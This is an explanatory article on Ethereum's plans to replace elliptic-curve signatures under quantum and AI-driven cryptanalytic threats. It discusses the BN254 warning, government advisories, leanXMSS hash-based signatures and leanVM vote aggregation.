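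Drake answers that each implementation will be formally verified from end to end. That can rule out many programming errors, but only if the specification describes the right behaviour, and it can't prove that the hash function is secure. Account owners could add some protection by requiring both an old and a new signature for a while, so that a forger would have to defeat both. This would make transactions larger and add more code to check.

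Client teams also have other security work to do. Kanchan Kaur, Consensys' protocol lead, says the Teku team gets about 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year and that the number has risen sharply as AI has become better at finding flaws. Consensys supports the faster target but thinks the combined load of reports, reviews, tests and releases could cause mistakes.

Ethlabs can partly answer this, because dropping Quick Slots and perhaps FOCIL would leave developers with less new code to check. That makes pqai27 more credible than a plan that brought the date forward and kept every feature, but pqai27 would still put the most delicate code on the shortest schedule.

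### Whether Ethereum could afford to wait

a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, argues that people often exaggerate how soon a dangerous quantum computer will arrive. It warns that urgent calls to replace everything overlook the costs of moving too early. The firm invests in the industry, but it has no obvious reason to want its investments left insecure.

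It usefully distinguishes encryption from signatures. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, so encryption needs replacing well before anyone can break it. But a forger can't use a future attack to sign a payment today, so Ethereum could safely keep its present signatures until shortly before an attack became possible, if developers knew when that would be.

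The firm wrote before the AI findings of late 2026, which make that date much harder to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) now considers post-quantum authentication, including signatures, an immediate need. He was interpreting a deliberately vague government notice and mainly advising internet security engineers. But if he is right, the main reason for replacing signatures later than encryption has largely disappeared.

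Ethereum might also be able to recover after an attack. Buterin (2024) argued in *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* that a rescue would be fairly simple. Developers would undo the blocks since the first large thefts and stop accounts from using their old signatures. Owners could then regain access by proving that they know the secret from which their wallet derived its private key. Wallets usually derive keys by hashing, so a thief who had worked out only the private key wouldn't know that secret.

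Such a rescue would require people to agree on when the thefts began and to cancel honest payments made since then. Owners whose keys don't come from such a secret might lose their funds. The plan also focuses on accounts, so it would help much less if someone forged validators' votes. Buterin presented it as an emergency measure. In December he warned, based on unverified rumours, that the curve validators use was "maybe within nation-state reach".

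More cautious statements have come from outside Ethereum. UK officials confirmed a weakness in current cryptography but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Nine Bitcoin developers said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack. Both statements are reasons not to panic, but neither group argued that Ethereum could put off work that will take years.

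Since the December disclosures, no prominent Ethereum developer or large staking company seems to have argued publicly that 2029 is too early, although the staking companies' staff would have to register new keys and run heavier software. The public objections are mostly to rushing the work or dropping other features.

### Where the positions differ

The participants disagree first about how near the threat is. If an attack on Ethereum's curves could come in 2027, a smaller upgrade that year would be worth much more than a complete one in 2029, and postponing FOCIL would make sense. If the danger is unlikely before 2030, the Foundation's September schedule leaves time to keep FOCIL and test more thoroughly. Monnot can call the threat uncertain and still support the 2027 target, because he only has to think an early attack is likely enough to justify delaying other features.

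They also differ on how much of the work developers can do separately. Ethlabs thinks Ethereum can protect validators and give accounts a way to switch before it restores full capacity. The Foundation's researchers wanted a complete, tested design before releasing any of the validators' part, which they had tied to a redesign of how blocks become final. If a post-quantum version of Gasper works well enough, developers could leave the redesign for later. If it doesn't, the 2027 target probably includes more new research than its short definition suggests.

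The remaining disagreement is about how quickly Ethereum can change without breaking something. Ethlabs expects the network to change faster if developers drop less urgent features. Dropping them will help only if the people who would have built Quick Slots and FOCIL can work on signatures and proofs instead, and if they have time to do so despite the growing number of bug reports.

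## Whether AI will weaken elliptic curves before quantum computers do

Wedderburn called AI the more urgent risk because it might find new mathematics that makes it easier to work out a private key from a public one, or find mistakes in the software around the cryptography. Only the first danger is a reason to give up elliptic curves. In early December, AI companies and the US government confirmed that AI had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They haven't named the algorithms, so the public doesn't know whether the weaknesses affect the curves behind Ethereum's wallets and validators.

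### Bugs and new mathematics

Bugs are the better-documented danger, and thieves rarely need to attack the cryptography to steal cryptocurrency. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit after tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers. The signatures were genuine, so hash-based signatures would not have prevented the theft.

AI models that find bugs can also help the people who maintain the software. A client team can often fix a bug within days, and other clients may not have the same one. A weakness in the elliptic curve that wallets use would affect every ordinary account at once, and replacing the curve takes years. Bugs are the more immediate danger, but they are a reason to check code, which the Foundation plans to do with formal verification, rather than to adopt new signatures.

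On the mathematical side, Wedderburn pointed to AI's improvements on decades-old algorithms. The effect of such an improvement depends on its size. Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits. A system with 128 bits of security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and it loses one bit each time someone finds a way to halve the work.

| Security | Steps needed | Time at 10²¹ steps a second |
|---|---|---|
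| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 billion years |
| 102 bits | 5 × 10³⁰ | 160 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2 weeks |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 20 minutes |

Bitcoin miners worldwide computed roughly 10²¹ hashes a second in late 2025. A step in an attack on an elliptic curve takes more work than a hash, so an attack would take longer than estimates based on that rate.

Ethereum's wallets have about 128 bits of security. An attack a thousand times faster than today's would reduce that to about 118 bits, which is still safe. Reducing it to 80 bits would take an attack about 280 trillion times faster. Advances that large do happen, because a better method can change how quickly the work grows with the size of the key. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cryptosystem, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 volunteers factored a 129-digit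 number in eight months, using better algorithms as well as faster computers.

### What the Riemann proof shows

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Basis Desk lists among the researchers' worries, is less relevant to elliptic curves than it sounds. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, implies that the number of primes below any given value stays very close to the estimate from a known formula. The two seem connected because elliptic-curve cryptography uses large primes.

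But the proof doesn't make private keys any easier to find. Mathematicians had checked more than ten trillion cases by computer and already expected the hypothesis to be true, and anyone designing an attack could simply assume it. In 1976, Gary Miller assumed a broader version of the hypothesis to show that his fast test for primes was reliable. A proof of that version would make people more certain of the test's answers, but it wouldn't make the test faster.

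Helmut Hasse proved a version of the hypothesis for elliptic curves in 1933. He showed that if a curve's arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, its number of points differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. If p is 101, for example, the curve has between 82 and 122 points. Cryptographers have relied on this result since they began building systems on curves in the 1980s, and it hasn't given attackers a shortcut. Knowing how many points a curve has doesn't reveal how many copies of G someone added together.

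The proof of the Riemann hypothesis matters more because it makes a long record of human failure less reassuring. Nobody has proved that elliptic curves are secure, and people trust them because specialists have spent about forty years failing to find a fast attack. Specialists also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before people working with AI succeeded.

The comparison is imperfect because most mathematicians thought the hypothesis was true and expected an eventual proof, while nobody knows whether a fast attack on a well-chosen curve is possible on an ordinary computer. The proof is a reason to doubt that people would have found such an attack by now if one existed, but it's hardly evidence that one does.

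### Warnings from October to December

Drake and Buterin each warned about AI's threat to cryptography in October 2026, before the Riemann proof. According to EconoTimes, Drake thought AI could expose weaknesses in algebraic systems within months, and expected attacks run on ordinary computers to become a risk in 2027 or 2028. The two forecasts are compatible because researchers often find a weakness in theory long before anyone can exploit it in practice.

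The first published example involved lattices, one of the possible replacements for curves. On 30 November, Anthropic released AI-assisted research that found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). One was ML-KEM, a US standard for encryption. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, assessed the results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), reports that outside cryptographers thought the research interesting but no threat to systems in use. Valsorda found it reassuring that AI companies were testing the new standards and that this was the best attack they had found.

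Two days later, the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure disclosed something more serious: AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* said the agencies did not consider this an "immediate and widespread threat".

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". This is the first of Wedderburn's two dangers, so the general part of his prediction had come true within two weeks.

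The official reassurances don't rule out an expensive attack on a few targets. Valsorda points out that a threat could be immediate without being widespread if only a few organisations could pay for the computing. OpenAI and Anthropic said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which doesn't rule out such an attack either. Large cryptocurrency wallets are unusually exposed because one success could repay the attack's cost, whereas few encrypted messages are worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a thief.

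According to CyberScoop, the companies' statement suggests that their technology isn't close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. That may be right, but according to the same article, neither the companies nor the government will say whether the weaknesses are partial or complete.

### Guessing which algorithms are weak

Valsorda tried to identify the algorithms from an advisory that the National Security Agency published the same day. The agency told organisations to check their systems for several kinds of cryptography, including pairing-based cryptography and every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. It didn't list RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also thought the attack was classical, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without progress in building quantum computers,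 and the agency hadn't mentioned any.

If he is right, Ethereum has a serious problem. Its wallets use a 256-bit curve called secp256k1. The validators' curve, BLS12-381, is in the same class despite the 381 in its name, because signatures use only part of the curve, and the number of points in that part is 255 bits long.

In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, the security engineer Ryan Hurst (2026) is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect those choices with or without a new attack. He thinks the urgency makes sense for the advisory's main audience, who run military and intelligence systems that may stay in service for decades.

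Hurst's objection weakens the inference considerably. The agency presented its list as examples of algorithms it had not approved under its current or previous rules. It had never approved Ethereum's curves, so they would have fit that description whether or not AI had found anything.

Other clues come from people who may have information they can't share. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his firm had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Many websites use that curve, as do some Ethereum wallets that sign with a phone's built-in security chip.

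Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a system broken when someone finds an attack clearly faster than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. A curve whose security fell from 128 bits to 110 could count as broken, although an attack at the rate in the table would still take about 41,000 years.

Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories, and described the move to post-quantum cryptography as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Two days later, the companies' statement confirmed that the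 weaknesses were mathematical. This didn't contradict the experts, because a weakened system may still be far from cracked.

Academic cryptographers might settle such an argument, but they have mostly stayed quiet about the unpublished findings. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised to keep them secret. He also cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and an early look at any findings. Such rules might keep a dangerous method secret for longer, but they would also make it harder for Ethereum's developers to learn that they need to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic argued against restrictions on their research, pointing out that other countries have laboratories too.

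### The warning about BN254

Drake and Sanso's notice of 6 December was the first official warning to name a curve that Ethereum applications use, BN254. The curve became popular partly because a fork in October 2017 added built-in functions to Ethereum clients that let contracts check proofs on it much more cheaply.

Tornado Cash uses these proofs to hide who is withdrawing money. A user deposits a fixed amount and keeps a secret, called a note. Later, the user withdraws to a new address with a SNARK proving that they hold the note for one of the deposits, without revealing which. Anyone who could forge the proof could take other people's deposits. Nobody can switch the existing contracts to another curve, so users have to withdraw their money themselves. Drake and Sanso told them to expect fake websites and never to share their notes.

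Other applications also depend on BN254. It is part of the default proving software for Noir, a programming language for SNARKs, according to the security firm Zellic's *BN254 security level*. Several rollups have submitted BN254 proofs to Ethereum to show that they processed their transactions correctly. A forged proof could let someone withdraw users' money from a rollup, unless the rollup's operators could step in.

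The notice's assurance that Ethereum itself is not at risk refers to the underlying protocol. Clients don't use BN254 to authorise ordinary payments, count validators' votes or check blobs. If a contract accepted a forged proof, the network would execute the contract correctly and the wrong person would get the money. Ether in an ordinary wallet would be unaffected, because moving it requires a signature on a different curve.

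| Curve | Used for | Has a practical pairing | Public warnings by 7 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 | Wallets | No | Valsorda suspects all 256-bit curves; the Foundation sees no need for ordinary wallets to act |
| BLS12-381 | Validators and blobs | Yes | Buterin no longer considers it "comfortably safe" |
| BN254 | Tornado Cash and other SNARK applications | Yes | The Foundation advises treating it as insecure |
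| P-256 | Websites and some phone-based wallets | No | Schneier's source calls it broken |

A pairing, the operation used to check validators' signatures together, links a curve to a second mathematical problem, about ordinary large numbers. The curve is only as safe as the easier of the two problems. The numbers in the second problem are about 3,050 bits long for BN254 and about 4,570 bits long for BLS12-381, which makes the problem harder for BLS12-381. This risk doesn't apply to wallets, because their curve, secp256k1, has no practical pairing.

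Human mathematicians had already weakened BN254 this way. Advances that began in 2016 cut its estimated strength from 128 bits to about 102, as Zellic explains, and the cryptocurrency Zcash moved to BLS12-381. Many Ethereum developers stayed with BN254 because the built-in functions were cheap and 102 bits still seemed too strong to break. Zellic saw no direct risk at the time but warned that further research could lower the figure.

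The Foundation was therefore warning that AI could break a curve that was already weakened. At the table's rate, losing another 12 bits of security would cut the time needed for an attack from 160 years to about two weeks. BLS12-381 started out stronger, so the same loss would still leave it well out of reach.

The Foundation's notice is hard to reconcile with Valsorda's reading of the government's advice. A weakness in all 256-bit curves would also threaten wallets, so the Foundation could not reasonably tell ordinary users that they were unaffected. A weakness limited to curves with pairings would fit the notice better. It would also fit Buterin's concern about BLS12-381, but not Schneier's report about P-256. There may be more than one finding, and some of the rumours may be wrong.

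The main dispute is whether anyone could carry out an attack in practice. Joyce and the British officials who saw no immediate threat, and the nine Bitcoin developers who knew of no concrete attack, were speaking about cryptography in general, before the BN254 notice. Their statements count against treating the notice as proof that an attack on Ethereum's own curves is near, but they don't rebut the notice itself.

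Researchers with a practical attack could prove that it works without publishing the method, by finding the private key for a public key that someone else had chosen. They couldn't prove a weakness this way if it still took too much computation to exploit. Outsiders may therefore have to trust the Foundation without proof for some time, but moving money out of Tornado Cash costs little compared with losing it.

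Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, reports that within about a day of the notice, Buterin extended its concern to BLS12-381. He also said work on a post-quantum way for validators to agree had sped up, but gave no date.

### The case against the AI threat

Cryptographers who doubt that AI will soon break ordinary curves have a good case. The best general method for attacking a well-chosen curve on a non-quantum computer is based on one John Pollard published in 1978. Researchers have since made it modestly faster, but they haven't found improvements comparable to those that made early RSA keys unsafe.

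The lack of progress also has a mathematical reason. In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that any attack using only the rule for adding points needs roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points, which is about 2¹²⁸ for Ethereum's wallets. To find a faster attack, AI would have to find some special feature of the curve to exploit, and secp256k1 has no known feature that would help enough.

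The largest practical attacks have also been on much smaller curves than the one Ethereum wallets use. In 2009, researchers in Lausanne used more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for about six months to solve the discrete logarithm problem on a 112-bit curve, which takes roughly 2⁵⁶ steps. The same approach would take about 2⁷² (nearly five sextillion) times as much work on a wallet's curve.

Thieves have had a strong incentive to find a better attack, because Bitcoin uses the same curve as Ethereum's wallets and people held more than a trillion dollars' worth of bitcoin in 2025. If an attack that needed little computing power were easy to find, someone would probably have used it by now. The sceptics can add that the one published attack found with AI on important cryptography, Anthropic's work on lattices, left the affected algorithms in use.

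The main reply is that all of this evidence, apart from the lattice work, comes from human research. Shoup's theorem doesn't rule out attacks that exploit a feature of curves nobody has noticed. BN254 lost about 26 bits of security after mathematicians made progress on the problem behind its pairing, and SIKE went from reserve candidate to a practical break within weeks. Neither attack worked on ordinary curves, but both showed how quickly confidence in a scheme can fall.

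Searching for attacks also suits AI better than some sceptics think, because ideas can be tested quickly, which isn't true of many research questions. Anyone can check a proposed private key by computing its public key, and researchers can test a new method on tiny curves before trying larger ones. An AI system can therefore try a very large number of ideas and get a reliable answer about each.

Hurst is excited by AI-assisted mathematics because it can show where confidence in cryptography is justified and where people need better designs. If several capable AI systems worked on a curve for years and found no weakness, that would be better evidence of security than anything available now. But the laboratories would have to publish their failures, which becomes less likely if governments restrict the research.

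A larger curve might give Ethereum more time, although a quantum computer would break it too. The National Security Agency still allows P-384 and RSA as stopgaps where organisations can't yet use post-quantum signatures, and Ethereum's developers could in principle do something similar. But validators would need one fork to change curves and another to adopt hash-based signatures, and wallet users would have to move twice.

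### Whether hash functions could fail as well

The worry that AI could break elliptic curves also applies to hash functions, and people have broken widely used ones before. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues found two inputs with the same MD5 output in 2004, about twelve years after MD5's publication. Researchers at Google and a Dutch institute did the same for SHA-1 in 2017.

Finding two inputs with the same hash is much easier than finding an input that produces a given hash. Nobody has published a practical way to do the latter, even for MD5. An attacker would have to do it to forge a signature like Alice's from her public key alone, so that part of a hash-based signature could survive a failure like MD5's. But such a failure would still harm Ethereum as a whole, because it uses hashes to identify blocks, accounts and contract code. Someone who could produce two inputs with the same hash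 might get different computers to accept different data under that hash. Because Ethereum already depends on hashes in this way, Wedderburn sees little added risk in using them for signatures too.

Hash functions also have a safety margin that researchers can measure. Practical methods for finding matching outputs have reached about six of Keccak's 24 rounds, on reduced versions. If AI extended them to 12 rounds, half would remain, and the designers of a new version could add more. Developers can use a larger elliptic curve, but a new idea about its structure might make even that curve much weaker than expected.

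The case for hashes would be weaker if AI discovered general methods for undoing complicated scrambling. Such methods could threaten most modern encryption, and switching signature schemes wouldn't protect Ethereum from them. No published work so far points to such an advance, and the known weaknesses involve mathematics with much more regular structure. The evidence favors hashes over curves, though it doesn't rule out unexpected advances.

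### How close quantum computers are

The algorithm for a quantum attack has existed since 1994, but no one has built a quantum computer that can run it against Ethereum's curves. A mathematical attack found by AI could run on computers that AI companies already have, though nobody outside a small group knows whether those companies have a usable algorithm. Progress on quantum computers can be tracked by qubit counts and errors, while a mathematical attack could become practical without any visible warning.

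Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break elliptic curves have nevertheless fallen quickly. In 2017, Martin Roetteler and colleagues at Microsoft calculated that breaking a 256-bit curve would take 2,330 logical qubits. In 2022, Mark Webber and colleagues estimated that a machine would need 13 million physical qubits to do it in a day. By March 2026, the Google team cited in *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* had lowered the estimate to about 1,200 logical qubits, and thought a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the curve within minutes.

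The same month, researchers at Caltech and the company Oratomic estimated that a slower design using individual atoms could break a 256-bit curve in days with about 26,000 qubits. Current machines have a few thousand. The attack would also require keeping errors very low across the whole machine for days, which nobody has done.

BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum's Quantum Defense* (2026) reported in March that most experts expected a quantum computer capable of breaking elliptic curves in the 2030s, while Buterin put the chance of one before 2030 at roughly 20%. Those forecasts support starting the upgrade now, but on their own would not justify the rush to finish in 2027.

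AI is arguably a more urgent risk than quantum computers because it has already found weaknesses in cryptography that people use. This holds even if the rumours about wallets and validators are false. There is a reasonable chance that neither wallets nor validators will face a practical classical attack this decade, but nobody can estimate that chance reliably, and anyone who found such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

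AI may also bring the quantum threat closer. Most of the fall in estimates of the quantum resources needed for an attack came from better algorithms and error correction, and AI could help improve both. If it does, quantum computers might become dangerous earlier than forecasts based on hardware suggest. NIST mentioned advances in both AI and quantum computing when it urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, and it plans to bring forward the dates for retiring older algorithms. Its 2024 draft schedule would have let some of them stay in use until 2035.

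## Replacing validator signatures, and the first test network

Buterin's doubts about the validators' curve give developers a reason to replace BLS signatures early. On 6 December he said Ethereum's roadmap had shifted towards hash-based cryptography, as Halvorsen reported. Under the current plan, validators would sign their votes with leanXMSS, a scheme that uses only hash functions, and leanVM would combine the votes. Client teams are already testing software for both. Nobody has yet shown that leanVM can combine a full network's votes in time, or that enough people will run the hardware it needs.

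A stolen validator key is less useful to a thief than a stolen wallet key. The thief could cast the validator's votes, and could make it lose part of its deposit by casting contradictory ones, but the remaining ether would normally still go to the owner's withdrawal address. The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team therefore ranks validator keys below ordinary accounts, exchanges' keys and the keys that control major contracts. But the danger grows with the number of stolen keys, and anyone who could forge votes for two-thirds of the staked ether could decide which blocks became final.

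### The cost of separate signatures

Ethereum has about a million validators, according to *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*. Each votes once every 32 slots, so about 31,250 vote in each 12-second slot. When they all cast the same vote, BLS can combine their signatures into 96 bytes.

A leanXMSS signature takes 3,112 bytes, according to the same proposal. Sent separately, 31,250 of them would come to about 97 megabytes a slot. A node would need 65 megabits a second just to receive them, on top of blocks and blobs, and would also have to send copies to its neighbours. Many home connections couldn't keep up, especially when uploading.

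The proposal's estimated load of more than 3 gigabytes a slot is roughly right only if all million validators vote in every slot. They don't today, but some designs for faster finality would have many more of them vote at once. The Foundation wants to redesign finality in the same series of forks, so the load could well grow.

Ethereum could also reduce the number of votes. Since May 2025, one validator has been able to hold up to 2,048 ether instead of 32, so large operators can merge their validators. About 42.4 million ether is staked, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum (ETH) Researchers Draft a Deposit-Contract Overhaul*. If every validator held the maximum, Ethereum would need fewer than 21,000 of them, and each slot's signatures would total about 2 megabytes. Developers can't count on that reduction, because merging is optional and someone with only 32 ether has nothing to merge.

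### How leanXMSS works

In Alice's scheme, each secret number could sign only one bit. leanXMSS uses a hash chain to sign three bits with each secret number. The validator's software picks a secret number, hashes it, hashes the result, and so on for seven hashes, then publishes the last value. To sign the digit 5, it reveals the value from the fifth hash. Anyone can hash that value twice more and check that the result matches the public value.

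A signature from a single chain would be easy to forge, because anyone who sees the value for 5 can hash it once to get the value for 6. leanXMSS prevents this by using several chains and requiring their digits to add up to a fixed total. Suppose the required total is 9 and a vote becomes the digits 2, 3, 3 and 1. A forger can raise the first digit to 3, but then has to lower another to keep the total at 9. Lowering a digit means going backwards along its chain, which requires reversing the hash function.

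The version that developers have been testing uses 46 chains, each with a digit from 0 to 7, and the digits must add up to exactly 200. The software gets the digits by hashing the vote together with a random number. The total averages 161, so most attempts miss, and the software tries new random numbers until one gives 200. Developers chose a high total because it reduces the work of checking a signature. The checker computes 122 hashes along the chains, instead of the 161 that an average total would require. Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues (2025) developed an encoding of this kind to better balance the size of a signature against the work of checking it.

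A set of 46 chains can safely sign only once, so the software prepares 2³² sets (about 4.3 billion), one for each future slot. It hashes the public ends of each set into a single value, then hashes those values in pairs through 32 levels until one 32-byte hash remains. That hash and a 20-byte random number, which keeps different validators' hashes separate, make up the public key. The key is 52 bytes long, only four bytes longer than a BLS key.

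A signature contains the 46 revealed values, the random number used to produce the digits, and 32 neighbouring hashes from the tree. With these, a checker can follow the chains to their ends, then work up the tree and see whether the result matches the validator's public key.

Each set belongs to one slot, whether or not the validator votes in it. The key therefore expires after 2³² slots, about 1,630 years at the current slot length. The long lifetime requires more computation at the start, because the software has to compute every set before it can produce the public key.

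### The danger of signing twice

Two different votes signed with the same set reveal different points on its chains. Together, these points may let a forger sign another vote for that slot. Other slots use other sets, so the rest of the key stays safe.

Many schemes similar to leanXMSS depend on the signer keeping an accurate record of used keys. If a computer fails and its owner restores an old backup, the record may be out of date, and the software may reuse a key. leanXMSS mostly avoids this problem by tying each set of keys to a slot number, so a restored machine can check the time and use the set for the current slot.

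A validator can still sign twice in the same slot. Some operators keep a second machine with the same key in case the first fails. If the two machines sign contradictory votes today, the validator loses part of its deposit. With leanXMSS, it would also expose that slot's one-time key. A validator might also have to propose a block and vote in the same slot, so developers need to give those two jobs separate one-time keys.

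SPHINCS+, another hash-based scheme, doesn't need a record of used keys. But checking one of its signatures takes roughly ten times as many hashes, and leanVM would have to prove all of them. Because validators already vote on a fixed timetable, Ethereum can use the scheme that does need a record more safely than most systems could.

### Why published sizes differ

The figure of 3,112 bytes assumes 64 chains, although the settings in the same proposal use 46. Wagner's *Comparing XMSS Parameters (conservative vs subMTU)* gives about 2,450 bytes for the 46-chain version. Developers have also tried a version with 42 chains and shorter hashes, which takes just under 1,200 bytes and would let nodes send each vote in a single internet packet.

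Wagner calculated that existing proofs guarantee about 135 bits of security against ordinary computers for the larger version, but only 78 for the smaller one. The lower figure means researchers can't yet prove that breaking the smaller version must take more than 2⁷⁸ steps, not that anyone knows how to break it that quickly. He thought a tighter proof might raise the figure to about 120 bits, but nobody had written it out in full.

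His main objection was that such proofs assume the hash function's outputs are completely random, while Poseidon, the function then in use, has a lot of mathematical structure. He considered the smaller version more reasonable with a conventional hash such as BLAKE3. By that reasoning, replacing Poseidon with Keccak also strengthens the case for smaller signatures, although for validators' votes, saving a kilobyte is a poor reason to give up a proof.

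### How leanVM combines votes

leanVM is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs one kind of program and proves that it ran correctly. Here the program checks leanXMSS signatures one after another. Zero Knowledge, a podcast that interviewed two of the developers, describes a machine with only four basic instructions and two built-in operations for the heaviest work. The developers kept it small partly to make formal verification easier.

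To make a proof, leanVM first records every step of the program in a large table. The entries must follow simple rules, such as one value being the sum of two others. leanVM then turns the table into polynomials and uses a hash tree to commit to their values, so that it can't alter them afterwards. It hashes the commitment to choose random points at which to test the rules. Whoever makes the proof can't pick convenient points, because changing the table changes the commitment and therefore the points.

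A few tests are enough because different polynomials rarely agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different curves like 3 + 5x + 2x² meet at most twice. So a false entry in the table produces a polynomial that differs from the correct one almost everywhere, and random tests are extremely likely to find the difference.

The finished proof contains the values at the tested points and the hashes that tie them to the commitment. Its size grows slowly with the number of signatures. Shukla, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured about 185 KiB for 125 signatures and 227 KiB for 1,000 (a KiB is 1,024 bytes) in *EIP-8292*, a draft proposal for combining validators' votes. The signatures themselves don't have to be sent any further. Each proof comes with a string of bits showing which validators signed, because Ethereum has to reward those who voted and penalise those who didn't.

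Nodes called aggregators would make the proofs, each collecting votes from some of the validators. They could then merge their proofs by running leanVM again to prove that it had accepted two or more earlier proofs. A block can include up to eight different votes, for example when validators disagree about the latest block, and its proposer would combine the proofs for these votes into one.

| One slot, if 31,250 validators cast the same vote | Size |
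|---|---|
| Combined BLS signature | 96 bytes |
| leanVM proof | 128 to 350 KiB |
| Separate leanXMSS signatures, smaller version | 37 megabytes |
| Separate leanXMSS signatures at 3,112 bytes each | 97 megabytes |

Developers hope to send a proof of about 256 KiB across the network in less than a second. It would be about 370 times smaller than the separate 3,112-byte signatures combined, but 2,700 times larger than the BLS signature it replaces. Sending one proof per slot would use about 1.9 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary home connection can handle.

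Combining the signatures fast enough is harder. On an Apple M4 Max, a high-end laptop chip, leanVM can prove about 1,000 signatures a second, so a single machine would need 31 seconds for one slot's votes. If 32 machines shared the work, each could finish its part in about a second. Merging the 32 proofs in pairs would then take five rounds of up to a second each, bringing the total to about six seconds, not counting transmission time. Validators today have about four seconds between sending their votes and sending the combined versions. Developers could merge more proofs at once or let votes reach blocks later, but they have little time to spare, and shorter slots would leave even less.

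All the validators' votes would also depend on leanVM never accepting a false statement. In June, Shukla and colleagues reported about 124 bits of security against ordinary computers and 62 against quantum ones, slightly below their targets of 128 and 64. An ordinary programming mistake seems a greater risk than this shortfall. Separate client teams normally protect Ethereum from one another's mistakes, but that protection shrinks if they all rely on the same proving code. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026) reported in November that leanVM was not ready for live use.

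### What would change for people who stake at home

Home stakers would first notice the change when creating a new key. The software has to prepare all four billion sets, which takes hours on a computer with 8 to 16 processor cores. They should do this on an offline computer, because the process uses the secret from which everything else derives. That secret is only 32 bytes long, so it is easy to back up.

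Everyday use is much lighter, and signing a vote takes very little work. The software stores only the top half of the tree and the parts covering roughly the current nine days and the next nine, and computes later parts when it needs them. The file takes up tens of megabytes, compared with about a kilobyte for a BLS key, and most of its contents don't have to stay secret. Two other drafts, ERC-8517 and ERC-8519, would standardise how wallets derive and encrypt the new keys, so people could move between clients.

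Making proofs needs stronger hardware. Shukla and colleagues timed how long leanVM took to prove 1,000 signatures on three machines:

| Processor cores | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 GiB | 11.0 seconds |
| 8 | 59 GiB | 3.7 seconds |
| 16 | 118 GiB | 2.6 seconds |

The memory figures are for the machines, while leanVM itself used 1.5 to 6.6 GiB, so a home staker would mainly need more cores. A two-core machine would spend nearly the whole slot on a small share of the votes. The draft therefore makes aggregation voluntary, and anyone who opts out would only have to check the finished proofs.

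This arrangement lets people with modest machines keep validating, but it makes them dependent on those who can afford better ones. If the available aggregators went offline or left out certain validators' votes, the network could have trouble finalizing blocks. Several independent aggregators would reduce the risk, since any one of them could include votes that others omitted. The draft includes no payment for aggregators, but large staking companies have a reason to do the work anyway because their income depends on the network running. A few of them could end up doing nearly all of it, which would create a new point of control in Ethereum just as FOCIL is meant to weaken an existing one.

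Proposing a block at home may also be harder than the draft suggests. Proposers are supposed to manage without an aggregator's hardware, yet they must combine the proofs for up to eight different votes. According to the draft, merging proofs takes more work as their number grows, but its timings cover aggregators and leave out this last step. With a million validators, each one proposes a block about every 139 days on average, so a slow machine would rarely cause trouble for the network, though its owner could miss an unusually valuable reward. Developers could let proposers hand the merging to someone else, as most already do with assembling blocks, but proposers would then depend on specialists for another task.

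### Choosing Keccak-256

Those measurements come from versions of leanVM built around Poseidon. Since then, the Foundation's researchers have compared five candidate hash functions and recommended Keccak-256, so developers will have to repeat the measurements.

Poseidon's arithmetic fits directly into the equations that most SNARKs use, whereas a conventional SNARK needs equations for every bit that Keccak scrambles. Newer proving methods have reduced that extra work, according to COIN360, a cryptocurrency data site. Drake said the change didn't mean that anyone had broken Poseidon. The researchers could choose a less convenient function, and they preferred one that people had studied for longer.

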